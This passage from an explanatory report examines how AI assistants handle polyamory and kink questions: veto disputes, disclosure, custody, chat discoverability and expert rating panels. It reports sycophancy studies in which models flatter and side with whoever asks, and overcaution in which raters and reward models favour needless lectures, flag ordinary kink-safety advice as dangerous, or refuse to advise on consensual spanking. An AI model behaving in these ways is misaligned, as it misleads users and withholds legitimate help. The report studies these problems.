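According to the publisher's description of Rickert and Zanin's *More Than Two*, the first edition sold over 175,000 copies. Polyfor.us' *On "More Than Two" and #MeToo*, an essay by a reader, recalls that much of the book's advice became almost common sense in the polyamorous community.

In February 2019, several of Veaux's former partners, including Rickert, publicly accused him of abuse. The essay's writer believed them and stopped recommending the book. Rickert wrote that the book was heavily skewed towards the dynamic between her and Veaux, and later that some of its advice was harmful. The allegations don't show that the argument about vetoes is wrong, because its soundness doesn't depend on its author's conduct, but they do suggest how it could be misused. Marcus could use the language of freedom to silence Claire by telling her that her distress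 is her own responsibility and that objecting to Nina is "control".

Rickert later acquired sole copyright to *More Than Two* and rewrote it with the educator Andrea Zanin. In *More Than Two (Eve's Version)*, on Brighter Than Sunflowers, she says they addressed sexism and problems with the first edition's ethical framework. The rewrite came out in September 2024, and the publisher now lists it as *The New More Than Two* (Rickert and Zanin, 2026), dated 20 October 2026. The publisher says the rewrite rejects "hyper-autonomy" as a distortion of earlier polyamorous thinking and adds material on abuse. An assistant that cites "More Than Two" should say which edition it means.

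### Defending a ranking that everyone knows about

Defenders of hierarchy think openness matters more than equality. Ready for Polyamory, an educational site, holds that hierarchy is fine as long as everyone knows about it. It blames much of the harm on "sneakiarchy", a ranking that a newer partner learns about only later. Freeform Coaching's *Let's Stop Using the Term "Non-Hierarchical"* argues that explicit agreements make any form of non-monogamy more ethical, and that abolishing ranks doesn't do so by itself.

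Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Marcus has obligations to his children and to Claire that he took on before he met Nina.
2. He may promise to put those obligations first.
3. If he tells a new partner about the promise at the start, she can decide whether she wants a relationship on those terms.
4. A ranking that she knowingly accepts therefore doesn't wrong her.

Some people want a hierarchy. *What Is Hierarchical Polyamory (And Is It Toxic)?* mentions people who date only members of established couples because the couple's priorities keep the new relationship from becoming more serious than the new partner wants. *Clarity is Kindness* suggests that a hierarchy can temporarily protect an existing bond while everyone adjusts.

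The argument justifies setting priorities, but not a veto. The children need Marcus at home on certain evenings, but that doesn't require him to stop seeing Nina on the others. Rickert thinks people often blur this distinction deliberately. They say "we have to put our children first", which nobody disputes, and once their critics go quiet, they go back to controlling the other relationship. She also accuses some secondary partners of misleadingly calling any unequal share of time a hierarchy.

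In an earlier post on Brighter Than Sunflowers, *Definitions* (2013), Rickert gives an alternative that would suit Claire. A parent whose working hours have changed can ask their partner for help getting the children to daycare and let the partner decide what to give up. Claire could say, "I need you here on Tuesdays and Thursdays," and let Marcus work out when to see Nina.

Even a newer partner who knows about a veto and accepts it after two dates may not foresee how it will feel after two years. Nina didn't know about the veto for her first six months, so a defence that relies on her knowledge fails for that period. She did stay for another year after hearing about it, although by then leaving would have been much harder for her.

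Vetoes over shared space are easier to justify. Poly.Land (2017) proposes a "good roommate standard", under which people shouldn't treat a live-in partner in ways that would be rude to a roommate, such as moving in someone hostile. If Marcus wanted Nina to live with them, Claire's refusal would concern her own home.

### Comparing primary and secondary partners

Balzarini and colleagues surveyed 1,308 polyamorous people who had one primary partner and one who wasn't primary. Participants rated both relationships, mostly on scales from 1 to 9:

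| Measure | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Family accepts the relationship | 7.95 | 4.29 |
| Friends accept the relationship | 8.45 | 6.28 |
| Secrecy about the relationship | 1.92 | 5.29 |
| Commitment | 8.54 | 6.31 |
| Satisfaction | 7.80 | 6.40 |
| Share of time together spent on sex | 20.7% | 37.1% |

The primary relationships had lasted more than eight years on average and the secondary ones a little over two, and 72% of participants lived with their primary partner. Neither fact fully explains the differences, which remained when Balzarini and colleagues controlled for relationship length, and also among people who lived with neither partner. The gap in family acceptance is the best evidence here for couple privilege. *A Narrative Review of the Dichotomy Between the Social Views of Non-Monogamy* reports that Mogilski and colleagues also found that non-monogamous people were more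 protective of their primary relationships.

None of this shows whether vetoes do harm. The survey didn't compare couples with and without a veto, and low commitment could be a cause or a result of ranking a partner second. A man whose wife can end his other relationship at any time might well hold back from committing to it. The participants were also rating their own partners, so Nina's view would appear only if she had a primary partner of her own and filled in the survey herself. Balzarini and colleagues collected the data from polyamorous websites and groups in 2012 and 2013, before *More Than Two* came out.

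### Taking a side through wording

An assistant rarely has to announce a position on hierarchy, because ordinary phrases can do it:

| Phrase | What it assumes | A more neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| "Hierarchy is unethical" | The critics are right | "Some polyamorous people reject all vetoes, and others accept ones that everyone knew about" |
| "Protect your marriage" | The couple matters more than the third person | "What have you promised Claire, and what have you promised Nina?" |
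| "She's using her couple privilege" | Having an advantage is the same as misusing it | "She is asking him to end it. What reasons does she give?" |
| "She's setting a boundary" | She will accept a refusal | "What will she do if he says no?" |

A model's training text may have given it a couple-centric bias, but polyamorous forums and guides could have given it the opposite one. If the 2014 edition did become common sense in the community, a model trained on years of online discussion might repeat its view of vetoes as settled fact and leave out Rickert's later doubts. This is speculation, though.

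People can also seem to be in the right because they use specialist vocabulary. Compost the Empire's opinion essay *Relationship Advice on Social Media Has Ruined Love & Relating* argues that people fluent in therapeutic jargon can appear morally superior and pass off avoidance as "autonomy". If Nina writes about "couple privilege" and Claire writes that she is "just really upset", an assistant shouldn't conclude from their wording that Nina has the better case.

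### Agreeing with whoever is asking

A more general problem is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases on average.

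In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had made either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiment, 804 people read a reply to an imaginary dispute, and the corresponding differences were 62% and 28%. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

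These experiments compared two kinds of chatbot, so they don't show whether people would have done better without one. Reddit users can also be wrong. But participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. Developers train models on human ratings, so Cheng and colleagues warn that users' approval can make models more sycophantic.

An assistant may favour one person in a dispute even when it has seen both sides. For Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter gave ChatGPT the transcript of an argument with her boyfriend. It took her side, suggested that she was doing too much emotional labour, and kept to that theme when she tried to get a more objective answer. She got a more useful reply by asking, "What's missing on my end?" This is one couple's experience, but other people can easily ask the same question.

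Older models also took sides based on people's names. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models 29 disputes between spouses and made them choose who was right. All 13 favoured women's names over gender-neutral ones, and favoured both over men's names. When a couple had one man's name and one woman's, the published bias scores imply that GPT-4o chose the woman about 60% of the time and the older text-davinci-002 about 82%. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and forcing a choice exaggerates how often an assistant would pick a winner. It is still a reason to check whether the answer about Marcus would change if he were called Maria.

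### Claire, Marcus and Nina each ask for help

Each of the three might describe the dispute differently. Claire writes, "My husband's girlfriend is wrecking our family, and we agreed I could veto anyone. How do I make him end it?" A sycophantic assistant would tell her she is right to protect her marriage.

If Marcus writes, "My wife is ordering me to dump someone I love. Do I have to?", the same assistant would sympathise with him for being trapped between two people. If Nina writes, "My boyfriend's wife is making him leave me. How do I get him to stand up to her?", it would tell her that she deserves a partner who doesn't treat her as disposable.

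An even-handed assistant might answer Claire like this:

"You can tell him what you need and what you'll do if nothing changes, but he has to decide whether to end the relationship with her. What has gone wrong since he met her? If he's missing evenings with the children, he owes you those whoever he's seeing, and you could start by asking for them. Did she know about the veto when they got together? If she didn't, that was unfair to her, and he should tell her so."

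To Marcus, it might say:

"You don't have to, but you did agree to this, and your wife is free to leave if you refuse. What is she unhappy about? If you've been missing time with your children, I think you should put that right whatever you decide. If your girlfriend didn't know about the veto from the start, you owe her an apology. If you end it, it would be fairer to tell her it's your decision than to let your wife take the blame."

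And to Nina:

"You can tell him what you want, but he has to decide whether to stay with you, and his wife is free to leave if he does. Did you know about the veto when you started seeing him? If not, he should have told you. Do you know why she's upset? If he's been missing time with his children to see you, he needs to put that right even if you two stay together. You can also decide whether you still want to be with him on these terms."

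The advice differs because the three can do different things, but the judgements stay the same. Marcus is responsible for his choice, he owes the children his time, and he should have told Nina about the veto. If the three compared their answers, they should find no contradictions. A researcher could test this by sending all three versions to the same model and checking whether its view of who is at fault changes depending on who is asking.

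The assistant also asks each of them about facts they left out. The replies may still mislead it, since Claire may sincerely believe that Nina knew. The assistant can then reasonably give them different answers because the facts appear to differ.

### When declining to judge is unfair

An assistant that tells Nina, "Every relationship is different, and only the three of you can decide what works," may be trying to stay neutral, but in practice it leaves the decision with Claire and Marcus, who made the rule without her. If Marcus asks how to break the news gently and the assistant only lists kind phrases, it has also accepted that the veto should go ahead. Cheng and colleagues note that suggestions can implicitly affirm a user's framing when they don't question it.

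Taking away a veto can also be unfair. Suppose Claire has no income and agreed to open the marriage only because Marcus said he would leave her otherwise. The philosopher Shotwell, in *Ethical polyamory, responsibility, and significant otherness*, wouldn't count that as consent. The veto might then be Claire's only protection, and an assistant that condemned all vetoes would be helping Marcus take it away. If he is also threatening her or controlling her money, the assistant should respond to possible abuse before it discusses hierarchy.

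The assistant can sensibly judge conduct that both camps condemn and describe the disagreement about the rest. Rickert's list of rights includes understanding any rules before entering a relationship, and Ready for Polyamory objects to hidden hierarchies. So the assistant can say that Marcus wronged Nina by not telling her about the veto for six months. It has less reason to say that the veto would have been wrong even if she had known about it from the first date, because thoughtful people in the same community disagree about that.

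Agreement between the camps doesn't prove them right. If most people who write about polyamory have a primary partner, they could all overlook the same harm to people like Nina. She may also ask, "Do you think vetoes are fair?" The assistant can then give its opinion, as long as it says that it is an opinion and would tell Claire the same thing. It might answer that a promise to put the children first seems fair, that a power to end someone else's relationship without hearing from them seems unfair, and that many polyamorous people would disagree.

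## Disclosure to partners, family, employers and courts

Marcus had a duty to tell Nina about the veto, but he has no duty to tell his boss about either relationship. Partners may need information about a relationship to decide what they are willing to do. Relatives and employers rarely need it, and a court can order someone to answer. An assistant that always recommends openness or always recommends secrecy will give some people bad advice.

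### What a partner needs to know

A partner has the strongest claim to be told something when it affects a risk they are taking or a promise they are relying on. Suppose a man in an open marriage has sex with another woman without a condom. His wife needs to know before she next has sex without one with him, because she could catch an infection. She doesn't need the other woman's name, unless the couple agreed to share names. If she has said she would rather not hear about his dates, he can respect that, but they still need a rule about condoms and testing. Many US states also have laws on exposing a partner to HIV, and these differ on what a person must disclose.

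Some local laws require married people to tell their spouse if they register a domestic partnership with someone else. *The Right to Practice Polyamory* (Tweedy, 2026) describes three places in Massachusetts that let more than two people register as domestic partners: Somerville (from June 2020), Cambridge (March 2021) and Arlington (April 2021). Somerville and Arlington require married people to get their spouse's consent before registering with someone else, so the spouse can block the registration but not the relationship. Cambridge only requires them to notify the spouse by certified mail.

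West Hollywood, California, approved a similar registry in November 2026, which is open to people who live elsewhere. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In a triad?* (2026), it gives partners the right to visit one another in hospital and some protection as tenants. It excludes couples who have already declared other partnerships, and one polyamorous resident told the council that this didn't describe her life at all. Registering creates an official record, so people who want hospital visiting rights have to give up some privacy.

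### Relatives and colleagues

A typical early question came from a woman who wondered whether to tell her sister that she was polyamorous before the sister met both partners at dinner. The sister has no right to know, but she will probably work it out during the meal and may prefer to be told beforehand. The woman should ask her partners first, because she would be disclosing their private lives too.

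Secrecy can also hurt a partner. Seattle's council heard from several polyamorous residents in September 2026, and KNKX's *Seattle makes polyamory, pansexuality and asexuality protected classes* (2026) quotes one of them on the pain of "being the person who is hidden". A man who never tells his parents about his girlfriend may be hurting her to protect himself.

An employer seldom has any use for the information, unlike a doctor treating a rope injury. The main exception is a relationship with a colleague, particularly one the user manages, since many employers have rules about that. Griffith describes a government employee he calls Caleb, who came to work visibly upset after a breakup. Caleb told his boss that he was polyamorous, partly because she ran an LGBTQ+ organisation at his workplace. She filed a sexual harassment complaint, alleging that his talk of polyamory had created a hostile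 environment. Investigators interviewed everyone in his division and read his emails. They found no evidence of harassment, but the investigation is a public record, so managers will learn about his polyamory whenever he applies for a promotion.

This is only Caleb's account, but it shows why someone should consider where the information could end up as well as whether the first listener seems sympathetic. An assistant might suggest that a user in his position start with "I'm going through a breakup", which would explain his mood without mentioning polyamory.

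In a 2008 NCSF survey of about 3,000 people in kink communities, 37.5% reported discrimination, harassment or violence. That figure is old, combines very different harms and, like those from the NCSF's later surveys, comes from volunteers. It also doesn't show how risky coming out is, because it doesn't compare people who told an employer with people who didn't. Griffith distinguishes anticipated stigma (expecting bad treatment) from received stigma (experiencing it directly). People who stay silent because they expect bad treatment will rarely find out whether they would have received it.

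### Cities that forbid discrimination

Federal employment law doesn't name relationship structure as a protected category. *The US cities where polyamorous relationships have legal protections* (James, 2026) lists ten cities, including Astoria, Oregon, and Hazel Park, Michigan. Somerville was the first, in March 2023, with rules on employment and police interactions (The 19th, 2023). The employment rule covers city employees and job applicants, according to JD Supra's *A New Protected Category*. Cambridge followed in November 2023, and the City of Cambridge's *Fair Housing Month Blog Series* (2026) mentions family structure and relationship status as protected classes.

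The West Coast laws differ in scope. *Lots of Love*, by the employment lawyers Wijekoon, Saechao and Munoz, compares most of them. Berkeleyside (2024) reports that Berkeley's law also protects single-parent and multi-generational households.

| City | Date | What the law covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | In force April 2024 | Jobs, housing, businesses, city-supported services | Wijekoon and colleagues |
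| Berkeley | Adopted May 2024 | Housing, businesses, city services; jobs unclear | Berkeleyside; Wijekoon and colleagues |
| Olympia | Adopted January 2026 | Jobs, housing | Wijekoon and colleagues |
| West Hollywood | Adopted March 2026 | Businesses; jobs unclear | Los Angeles Times; Wijekoon and colleagues |
| Portland, Oregon | In force April 2026 | Jobs, housing, businesses open to the public | Wijekoon and colleagues |
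| Seattle | Adopted September 2026, in force June 2027 | Jobs, housing | KNKX |

A Seattle employee who comes out at work in January 2027 will do so five months before the new law takes effect. A law in the city where someone lives also may not apply to an office in the next town.

Even where a law applies, it can help someone only after the harm is done. In Oakland, a person who suffers discrimination has three years to sue and can recover three times their actual losses, but they would still have to prove why they lost the job. Wijekoon and colleagues knew of no legal challenge to any of these laws when they wrote, but they expected opponents to try to block them.

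None of the quoted definitions mentions kink. Portland's and Oakland's include "consensual sexual and/or intimate relationships", and a lawyer could argue that this protects a monogamous couple with a dominant and a submissive partner. It is unclear whether a court would agree, so an assistant shouldn't tell a kinky employee in Portland that the law protects them.

Seattle widened its definition of sexual orientation to include consensual relationships with several partners, but an Australian court declined to read the term so broadly in *Bunning v Centacare* (2015). A woman had lost her job at a Catholic agency after her employer learned that a polyamory group's website listed her as a contact, and she claimed sexual orientation discrimination. The judge dismissed the claim because he saw polyamory as behaviour, while Australia's Sex Discrimination Act defined orientation by the sex of the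 people someone is attracted to. The ruling is more than ten years old, so an Australian employee would need a lawyer to check the current position.

### Polyamory in a custody case

US family courts decide custody according to the best interests of the child. State laws list factors for the judge to weigh, such as safety, stability and who has been looking after the child. The dispute is over whether a judge may count a parent's sex life against them without evidence that it harms the child.

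In *V.B. v. J.E.B.* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeal court reversed a custody order partly because the trial judge had wrongly used a father's polyamorous past against him, according to Midpage's summary of the case. The children had been born while their mother was in a relationship with both their father and her husband. In December 2011 the trial judge had given the grandparents sole legal custody and primary physical custody, leaving each parent two days a month. The appeal court also found that the judge hadn't properly applied the legal presumption in favour of parents.

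The NCSF's *Pennsylvania court rules that father should not have been deprived of custody* reports that the appeal court said the judge's "general disfavor of polyamory" had played a part in the custody decision, although the judge denied it. The court found that the father's earlier relationship hadn't harmed the children, and compared the case with others in which a parent's sexual conduct was irrelevant without evidence of harm.

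The ruling is encouraging for polyamorous parents, but this father was no longer polyamorous by the time of the trial, and the presumption favoured him because his opponents were grandparents. A mother with two current partners who is in dispute with the child's father would have neither advantage. He also had to wait nine months for the order to be reversed.

The same court later rejected a father's attempt to use a mother's sex work on OnlyFans against her, and observed that "morality is not an enumerated factor" in the custody law. Fox Rothschild's *Superior Court Fans on Claim That Mother's Sex Work Should Affect Custody* (2024) notes that the father had seemed to be winning for the first three years, so a parent with the better legal argument can still appear to be losing for years.

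A serious argument against requiring evidence of harm is that judges have to predict how a child will fare, and may act too late if they wait for visible harm. A judge may well want to know whether several adults are moving in and out of a child's home. But the judge can ask that about any parent who dates, and the answer depends on who the adults are and how long they stay. Two partners who have been around for six years may be less disruptive than a series of boyfriends.

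Even when the rule is fair, a parent may not get a fair hearing. Ansara gives the example of people finding a polyamorous parent less believable about parenting because of the stigma. The philosopher Miranda Fricker would call this testimonial injustice. An appeal court can correct a judge who openly condemns polyamory more easily than one who just doesn't believe the parent.

These rulings don't concern BDSM, but the same reasoning might protect a kinky parent, particularly as psychiatry no longer treats an interest in BDSM as a disorder if it causes no distress. This is an inference, though, and a judge might distinguish the cases.

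### Telling an assistant

Someone who asks an AI assistant whether to come out is already disclosing private information to the company that runs it. The chat may stay in the account for years, and anyone who uses the family tablet may be able to read it. A work account is riskier. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) advises companies to warn staff that prompts and answers may be company records. An employee who asks a work assistant about polyamory may therefore be telling their employer without meaning to.

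Chats can also end up in court. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that a growing number of Americans have had private conversations made public this way. Courts generally treat chats like emails, as Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains, and a user who can log in and download them probably has to hand over any relevant ones. Once a duty to preserve evidence applies, deleting them can make matters worse. Deleting chats hasn't always erased them either. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had asked it to delete, though that obligation ended for new chats in the autumn.

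Two legal protections might apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication with a lawyer to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) that neither protected documents that an executive facing fraud charges had created with Claude to work out his defence and then sent to his lawyers. Privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to third parties, including regulators. The work-product doctrine didn't apply because the executive had acted on his own initiative, so the documents weren't his lawyers' work.

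Other courts have been more protective. Gunderson Dettmer counts four civil rulings in 2026 that shielded at least some AI-assisted preparation for a lawsuit. In June the Texas Business Court protected most of a businessman's ChatGPT conversations because the state's rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", with or without a lawyer, according to the National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*. A day later a New York court blocked a subpoena for the AI chats of a man representing himself. It found that he could expect some privacy even though a company stored what he typed, according to Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*.

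All four decisions come from trial courts, and they protect preparation for a lawsuit. A mother who asked about jealousy two years before her divorce wasn't preparing for one, so her most intimate chats may be the least protected. Her lawyer could still object that they are irrelevant to custody. Some chats carry a further danger, for example when a user in England describes strangling a partner who was seriously hurt.

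The companies don't promise secrecy. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy lawsuit, arguing that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). A user who describes her marriage to a sympathetic chatbot could easily assume that the conversation is private.

### A mother asks whether to tell the judge

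Suppose Rosa writes, "My ex is going for primary custody of our daughter, who's six. I've had two partners for three years and he doesn't know. Should I tell the judge I'm polyamorous?"

An assistant might answer:

"Your ex's lawyer may be able to get this chat, so it's safest to leave out names and details as you tell me more. It's also important not to delete anything, because you may have a duty to keep it. The judge has to decide what's best for your daughter. In some states, being polyamorous shouldn't count against you unless it harms her, but judges differ. I wouldn't raise it with anyone involved in the case until you've spoken to a family lawyer in your state. If someone asks before then, you shouldn't lie, but you can say you want to talk to your lawyer first. For that meeting, it would help to note on paper who looks after your daughter, who stays at your home and how long she's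 known them. I'd also ask that you not tell her to keep your partners secret."

The warning about the chat comes first because it is useless once Rosa has typed the details. For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't ask about her partners, though asking for more detail would normally be right. Mondaq's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You To Stop Using ChatGPT* goes further and tells parents never to use a public chatbot to brainstorm custody arguments, which is sensible advice for someone with a lawyer. But its claim that legal protection is unavailable relies on the New York fraud case, and people who represent themselves may have more protection under the later rulings.

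The assistant can explain the general standard, but Rosa needs a lawyer for questions like these:

- How have judges in her county treated similar parents?
- Does any existing order stop partners from staying overnight when her daughter is there?
- If her ex is likely to find out anyway, should her lawyer raise it first?
- Which messages and chats does she have to hand over, and can she object to questions about her sex life?

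An assistant should refer her to a lawyer because her ex might use this against her, not because it disapproves. It should do the same, for the same reason, for a mother whose new boyfriend has just moved in.

An assistant that tells Rosa "honesty is the best policy" could do her serious harm. If she volunteers the information at a mediation session, an ex who had been willing to share custody might decide that he can win sole custody. She would also expose her two partners, one of whom might work for someone like Caleb's boss. The advice confuses lying with declining to volunteer something, and the assistant wouldn't bear any of the consequences.

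Advice to hide a relationship can do as much damage as advice to disclose it. Suppose Rosa tells a custody evaluator that one partner is a lodger, and her six-year-old daughter later mentions that he sleeps in Mummy's room. The evaluator now has a reason to doubt everything else Rosa has said, including what is true about her parenting. If Rosa repeats the story under oath, she may commit perjury. Having to keep the secret from her father also puts a strain on the daughter, which a judge could reasonably count as harm even if the polyamory itself had not harmed her.

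If Rosa can't afford a lawyer, the assistant can suggest legal aid or the court's self-help centre, and help her prepare questions that don't identify anyone. She may have to rely on the assistant more than a richer parent would. Whether a court would protect those chats from disclosure depends partly on where she lives.

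## How community educators judge the answers

A family lawyer could check the advice to Rosa, but it is less clear who should check an answer about a bullwhip or a veto. Anyone can call themselves a kink or polyamory educator, and few doctors have experience with whips. The people whose ratings train the models may know nothing about either subject.

### What each judge knows

| Judge | Likely to know | May miss | Possible interest |
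|---|---|---|---|
| Community educator | Technique, beginners' mistakes, what is normal in a scene | Medical detail; people who got hurt and left | Selling classes; defending the community's reputation |
| Clinician | Injuries, infections, mental illness | People who never need treatment | Avoiding blame for a harm |
| Ordinary rater | Whether an answer is clear and polite | Whether it is true | Little, beyond personal taste |

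Educators often learn their skills outside formal education. In Scientific American's *Dominatrices Are Showing People How to Have Rough Sex Safely*, a teacher called Chase opens a kink whip class by mentioning having studied with circus and Renaissance fair performers. Chase is more likely than a surgeon to know whether a pillow makes a good practice target, though a surgeon knows how a whip can injure an eye. Self-taught experts vary in expertise, and some admit their limits. In *Beyond Monogamy*, the hosts of the polyamory podcast Multiamory tell listeners that they have read a lot about relationships but aren't doctors.

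Educators may also have a financial interest in how AI is judged. Emily Anne (2023), the head coach of a BDSM coaching business, calls AI a "unique tool" for dominants in *How AI-Powered Prompts Can Help You Become a Better Dominant*, a post that also advertises the business's bonus class on AI. A teacher who loses beginners to free chatbots would have an incentive to criticize them.

Clinicians don't always apply their professional standards in the same way. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers about mental health from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. They shared a calibrated rubric, but their agreement scores were between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.4. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews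 suggested that they held different philosophies, prioritizing safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. None of the questions was designed to be about kink, but the psychiatrists could easily disagree in the same way about how to answer a frightened submissive.

In Anthropic's public "helpful and harmless" dataset, ordinary raters marked the better of two answers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes it as the first open dataset to define those two goals, which developers later used in training Gemini and Llama 2. *SEAL* (2024) labelled its contents and found sexually explicit text in 0.3% of the preferred answers and 0.7% of the rejected ones. Raters may have rejected explicit text because nobody had asked for it, rather than out of distaste. Refusals made up 4.8% of both groups, so raters showed no general preference for them.

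Training data can still favor a lecture over a brief refusal, as in one example from *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A user asks for a "hot picture" of a pop singer. A brief refusal is labeled wrong. A long reply is labeled right, though it declines to assist with masturbation, which the user hadn't mentioned, and recommends a medical professional.

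Ning and colleagues also show how automated raters can disagree about kink. In one example, a new submissive asks how to find a reputable dominant, and the answer suggests local social events, several non-sexual conversations, a safeword, and wariness of anyone who ignores limits. An educator would probably consider this fairly standard advice. A conventional reward model (a program that predicts raters' preferences) scored it 0.67, while the researchers' own model scored it 0.32. The two scales may not be equivalent, but the second score means that the researchers' model rated the answer more likely bad than good. That model bases its scores on machine-written arguments for and against each answer, and the argument against this one was that it encouraged "potentially dangerous activities".

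### What educators have said

Alesandra Madison, one of two educators WIRED interviewed in 2026, finds AI useful for writing scripts and tasks but says it lacks intuition. Her reputation is self-reported, since the podcast that introduces her as a renowned BDSM educator, Dom Sub Living, is one she hosts. Her judgement is plausible for scripts and tasks, because a person can discard a bad suggestion before anyone acts on it. It isn't evidence of whether an assistant gives accurate advice about nerves.

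The other educator, Amp Somers, saw a chatbot start threatening castration, and he worries about what it was trained on. Threats are part of role-play, so the incident is poor evidence about the quality of a chatbot's advice. His worry about sources is more relevant, because a model whose training material on kink was mostly pornography could give bad advice in a calm tone.

In Dallas Voice's *Experiment shows AI’s shortcomings, dangers*, a columnist who teaches classes on leather and BDSM asked ChatGPT about both. It gave a "boiler plate" statement about consent, limits and danger, which matched what the columnist tells students but sounded unnatural. Red Back Porch's *Artificial Intelligence on Spanking* (2022) found that an AI rejected consensual spanking between adults but gave good advice on impact play, including negotiation and learning from experienced players. Spanking is a form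 of impact play, so the AI's answer seems to have depended on which term was used. Someone who didn't know the jargon might not have noticed the contradiction.

The guest article that Tenebris wrote for the NCSF is about using AI responsibly rather than the quality of its answers. Tenebris is a practising dominatrix with more than 20 years in consulting, and she wrote it after someone blocked her on social media for using AI. She applies the steps of Explicit Prior Permission to the technology:

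- Partners agree beforehand what one of them may upload, such as notes on past scenes.
- People keep the final say over anything the AI drafts or recommends.
- Anyone can opt out, for example by asking organisers not to use their attendance records to plan events.
- Users learn the technology's limits, including its confident mistakes.
- They treat a partner's data as something they could harm, and remove identifying details where possible.

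Of the five rules, the one about data matters most when users ask for advice. Someone who pastes in a partner's limits list to get feedback has disclosed details of that partner's sex life, and the partner may never find out. Users who follow all five rules can still get wrong answers about rope bondage.

These are the opinions of individual educators, most of whom tried only a few questions on models that developers have since replaced. Nobody appears to have published a study in which kink or polyamory educators systematically rated AI advice.

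### Complaints about role-play

Much of the published commentary concerns bots that act as partners. Multiamory's *AI Relationships*, for example, discusses loneliness and grief for a lost robot. The Daily Beast's *How AI Chatbots Are Disrupting the Financial Domination Kink* covers bots that play dominants to people who enjoy handing over money. Emme Witt-Eden, a former dominatrix, told the Daily Beast that paying a woman and getting only a bot could increase the humiliation a submissive feels. Disappointment can therefore be part of the appeal of role-play, which isn't true of advice about a numb hand. Counting complaints about both as evidence that AI is bad at kink would make its advice look worse, or at least better studied, than it is.

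### Ratings of other sexual advice

Medical researchers have built panels that kink educators could copy. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, experts rated answers to 195 real questions from a Melbourne clinic's phone line, without knowing whether a nurse or a chatbot had written each one. Alice, a chatbot with special instructions for the task, was correct 85.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for ordinary ChatGPT. Some questions were about things like the clinic's opening hours, which put a general chatbot at a disadvantage. The researchers also used only questions that experienced nurses could answer correctly, so the study can't show how chatbots compare with nurses on harder ones.

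In *Can ChatGPT-5 educate the public about vasectomy?*, Albaz, Erbatu and colleagues (2026) used a more varied panel of four urologists, two public health specialists, a gynaecologist and a fertility nurse. The panellists scored ten answers separately for accuracy, completeness, clarity, tone, usefulness and whether they would recommend the answer. The choice of judges can affect the result even within one profession. Younger surgeons were harder to satisfy in *Evaluation of ChatGPT Responses About Sexual Activity After Total Hip Arthroplasty*.

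### Designing a panel

A kink panel could start with 100 questions from beginners and experienced people, including conventional versions of some questions. Using real chats would require the partner's permission as well as the user's. Educators should write some of the answers, as the nurses did in Melbourne, because a chatbot's score means little without a good teacher's score to compare it with. The judges shouldn't know who wrote each answer.

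They would then score each answer on a written rubric:

| Item | Question for the judge | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Which claims are false or unsupported? | Clinicians for medical claims, educators for technique |
| Specificity | Could the reader act on this without guessing? | Educators, and some beginners |
| Tone | Does it scold or flatter the user? | Everyone |
| Omission | What did the reader need that isn't there? | Educators and clinicians |

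To catch omissions, judges should list what a good answer needs before they read any answers. Otherwise they may not notice that a fluent answer about suspension never mentions falls. They should also score tone separately, because a judge who likes an answer's manner may be too generous about its facts. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated chatbots' answers above those of human therapists on every measure, though people remained unsure how well such answers would work in therapy.

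Narrow questions should also improve agreement. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in mental health, reports agreement of 0.77 between clinicians after its developers narrowed the rubric's questions and arranged them in a flow. That is much higher than the agreement between the psychiatrists, although the tasks and statistics differ. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts agreed well on how far a reply soothed the user (0.80) but much less on a measure called "Endorse" (0.40). If that measure is what its name suggests, a panel should expect to disagree about whether an assistant was right to side with Claire.

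The panel should correct its agreement for chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two educators check 100 answers for a missing danger. Both find one in 20 answers, both find none in 60, and each finds one in ten answers that the other passes. They agree 80% of the time, but since each flags 30 answers, they would agree on about 58% by luck (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

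(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

An average rating is more reliable when it includes more judges. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a single expert's ratings of simulated counselling had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales. If one judge's reliability is r, the average of k judges has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.25, the average of three judges has a reliability of 0.50, and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75.

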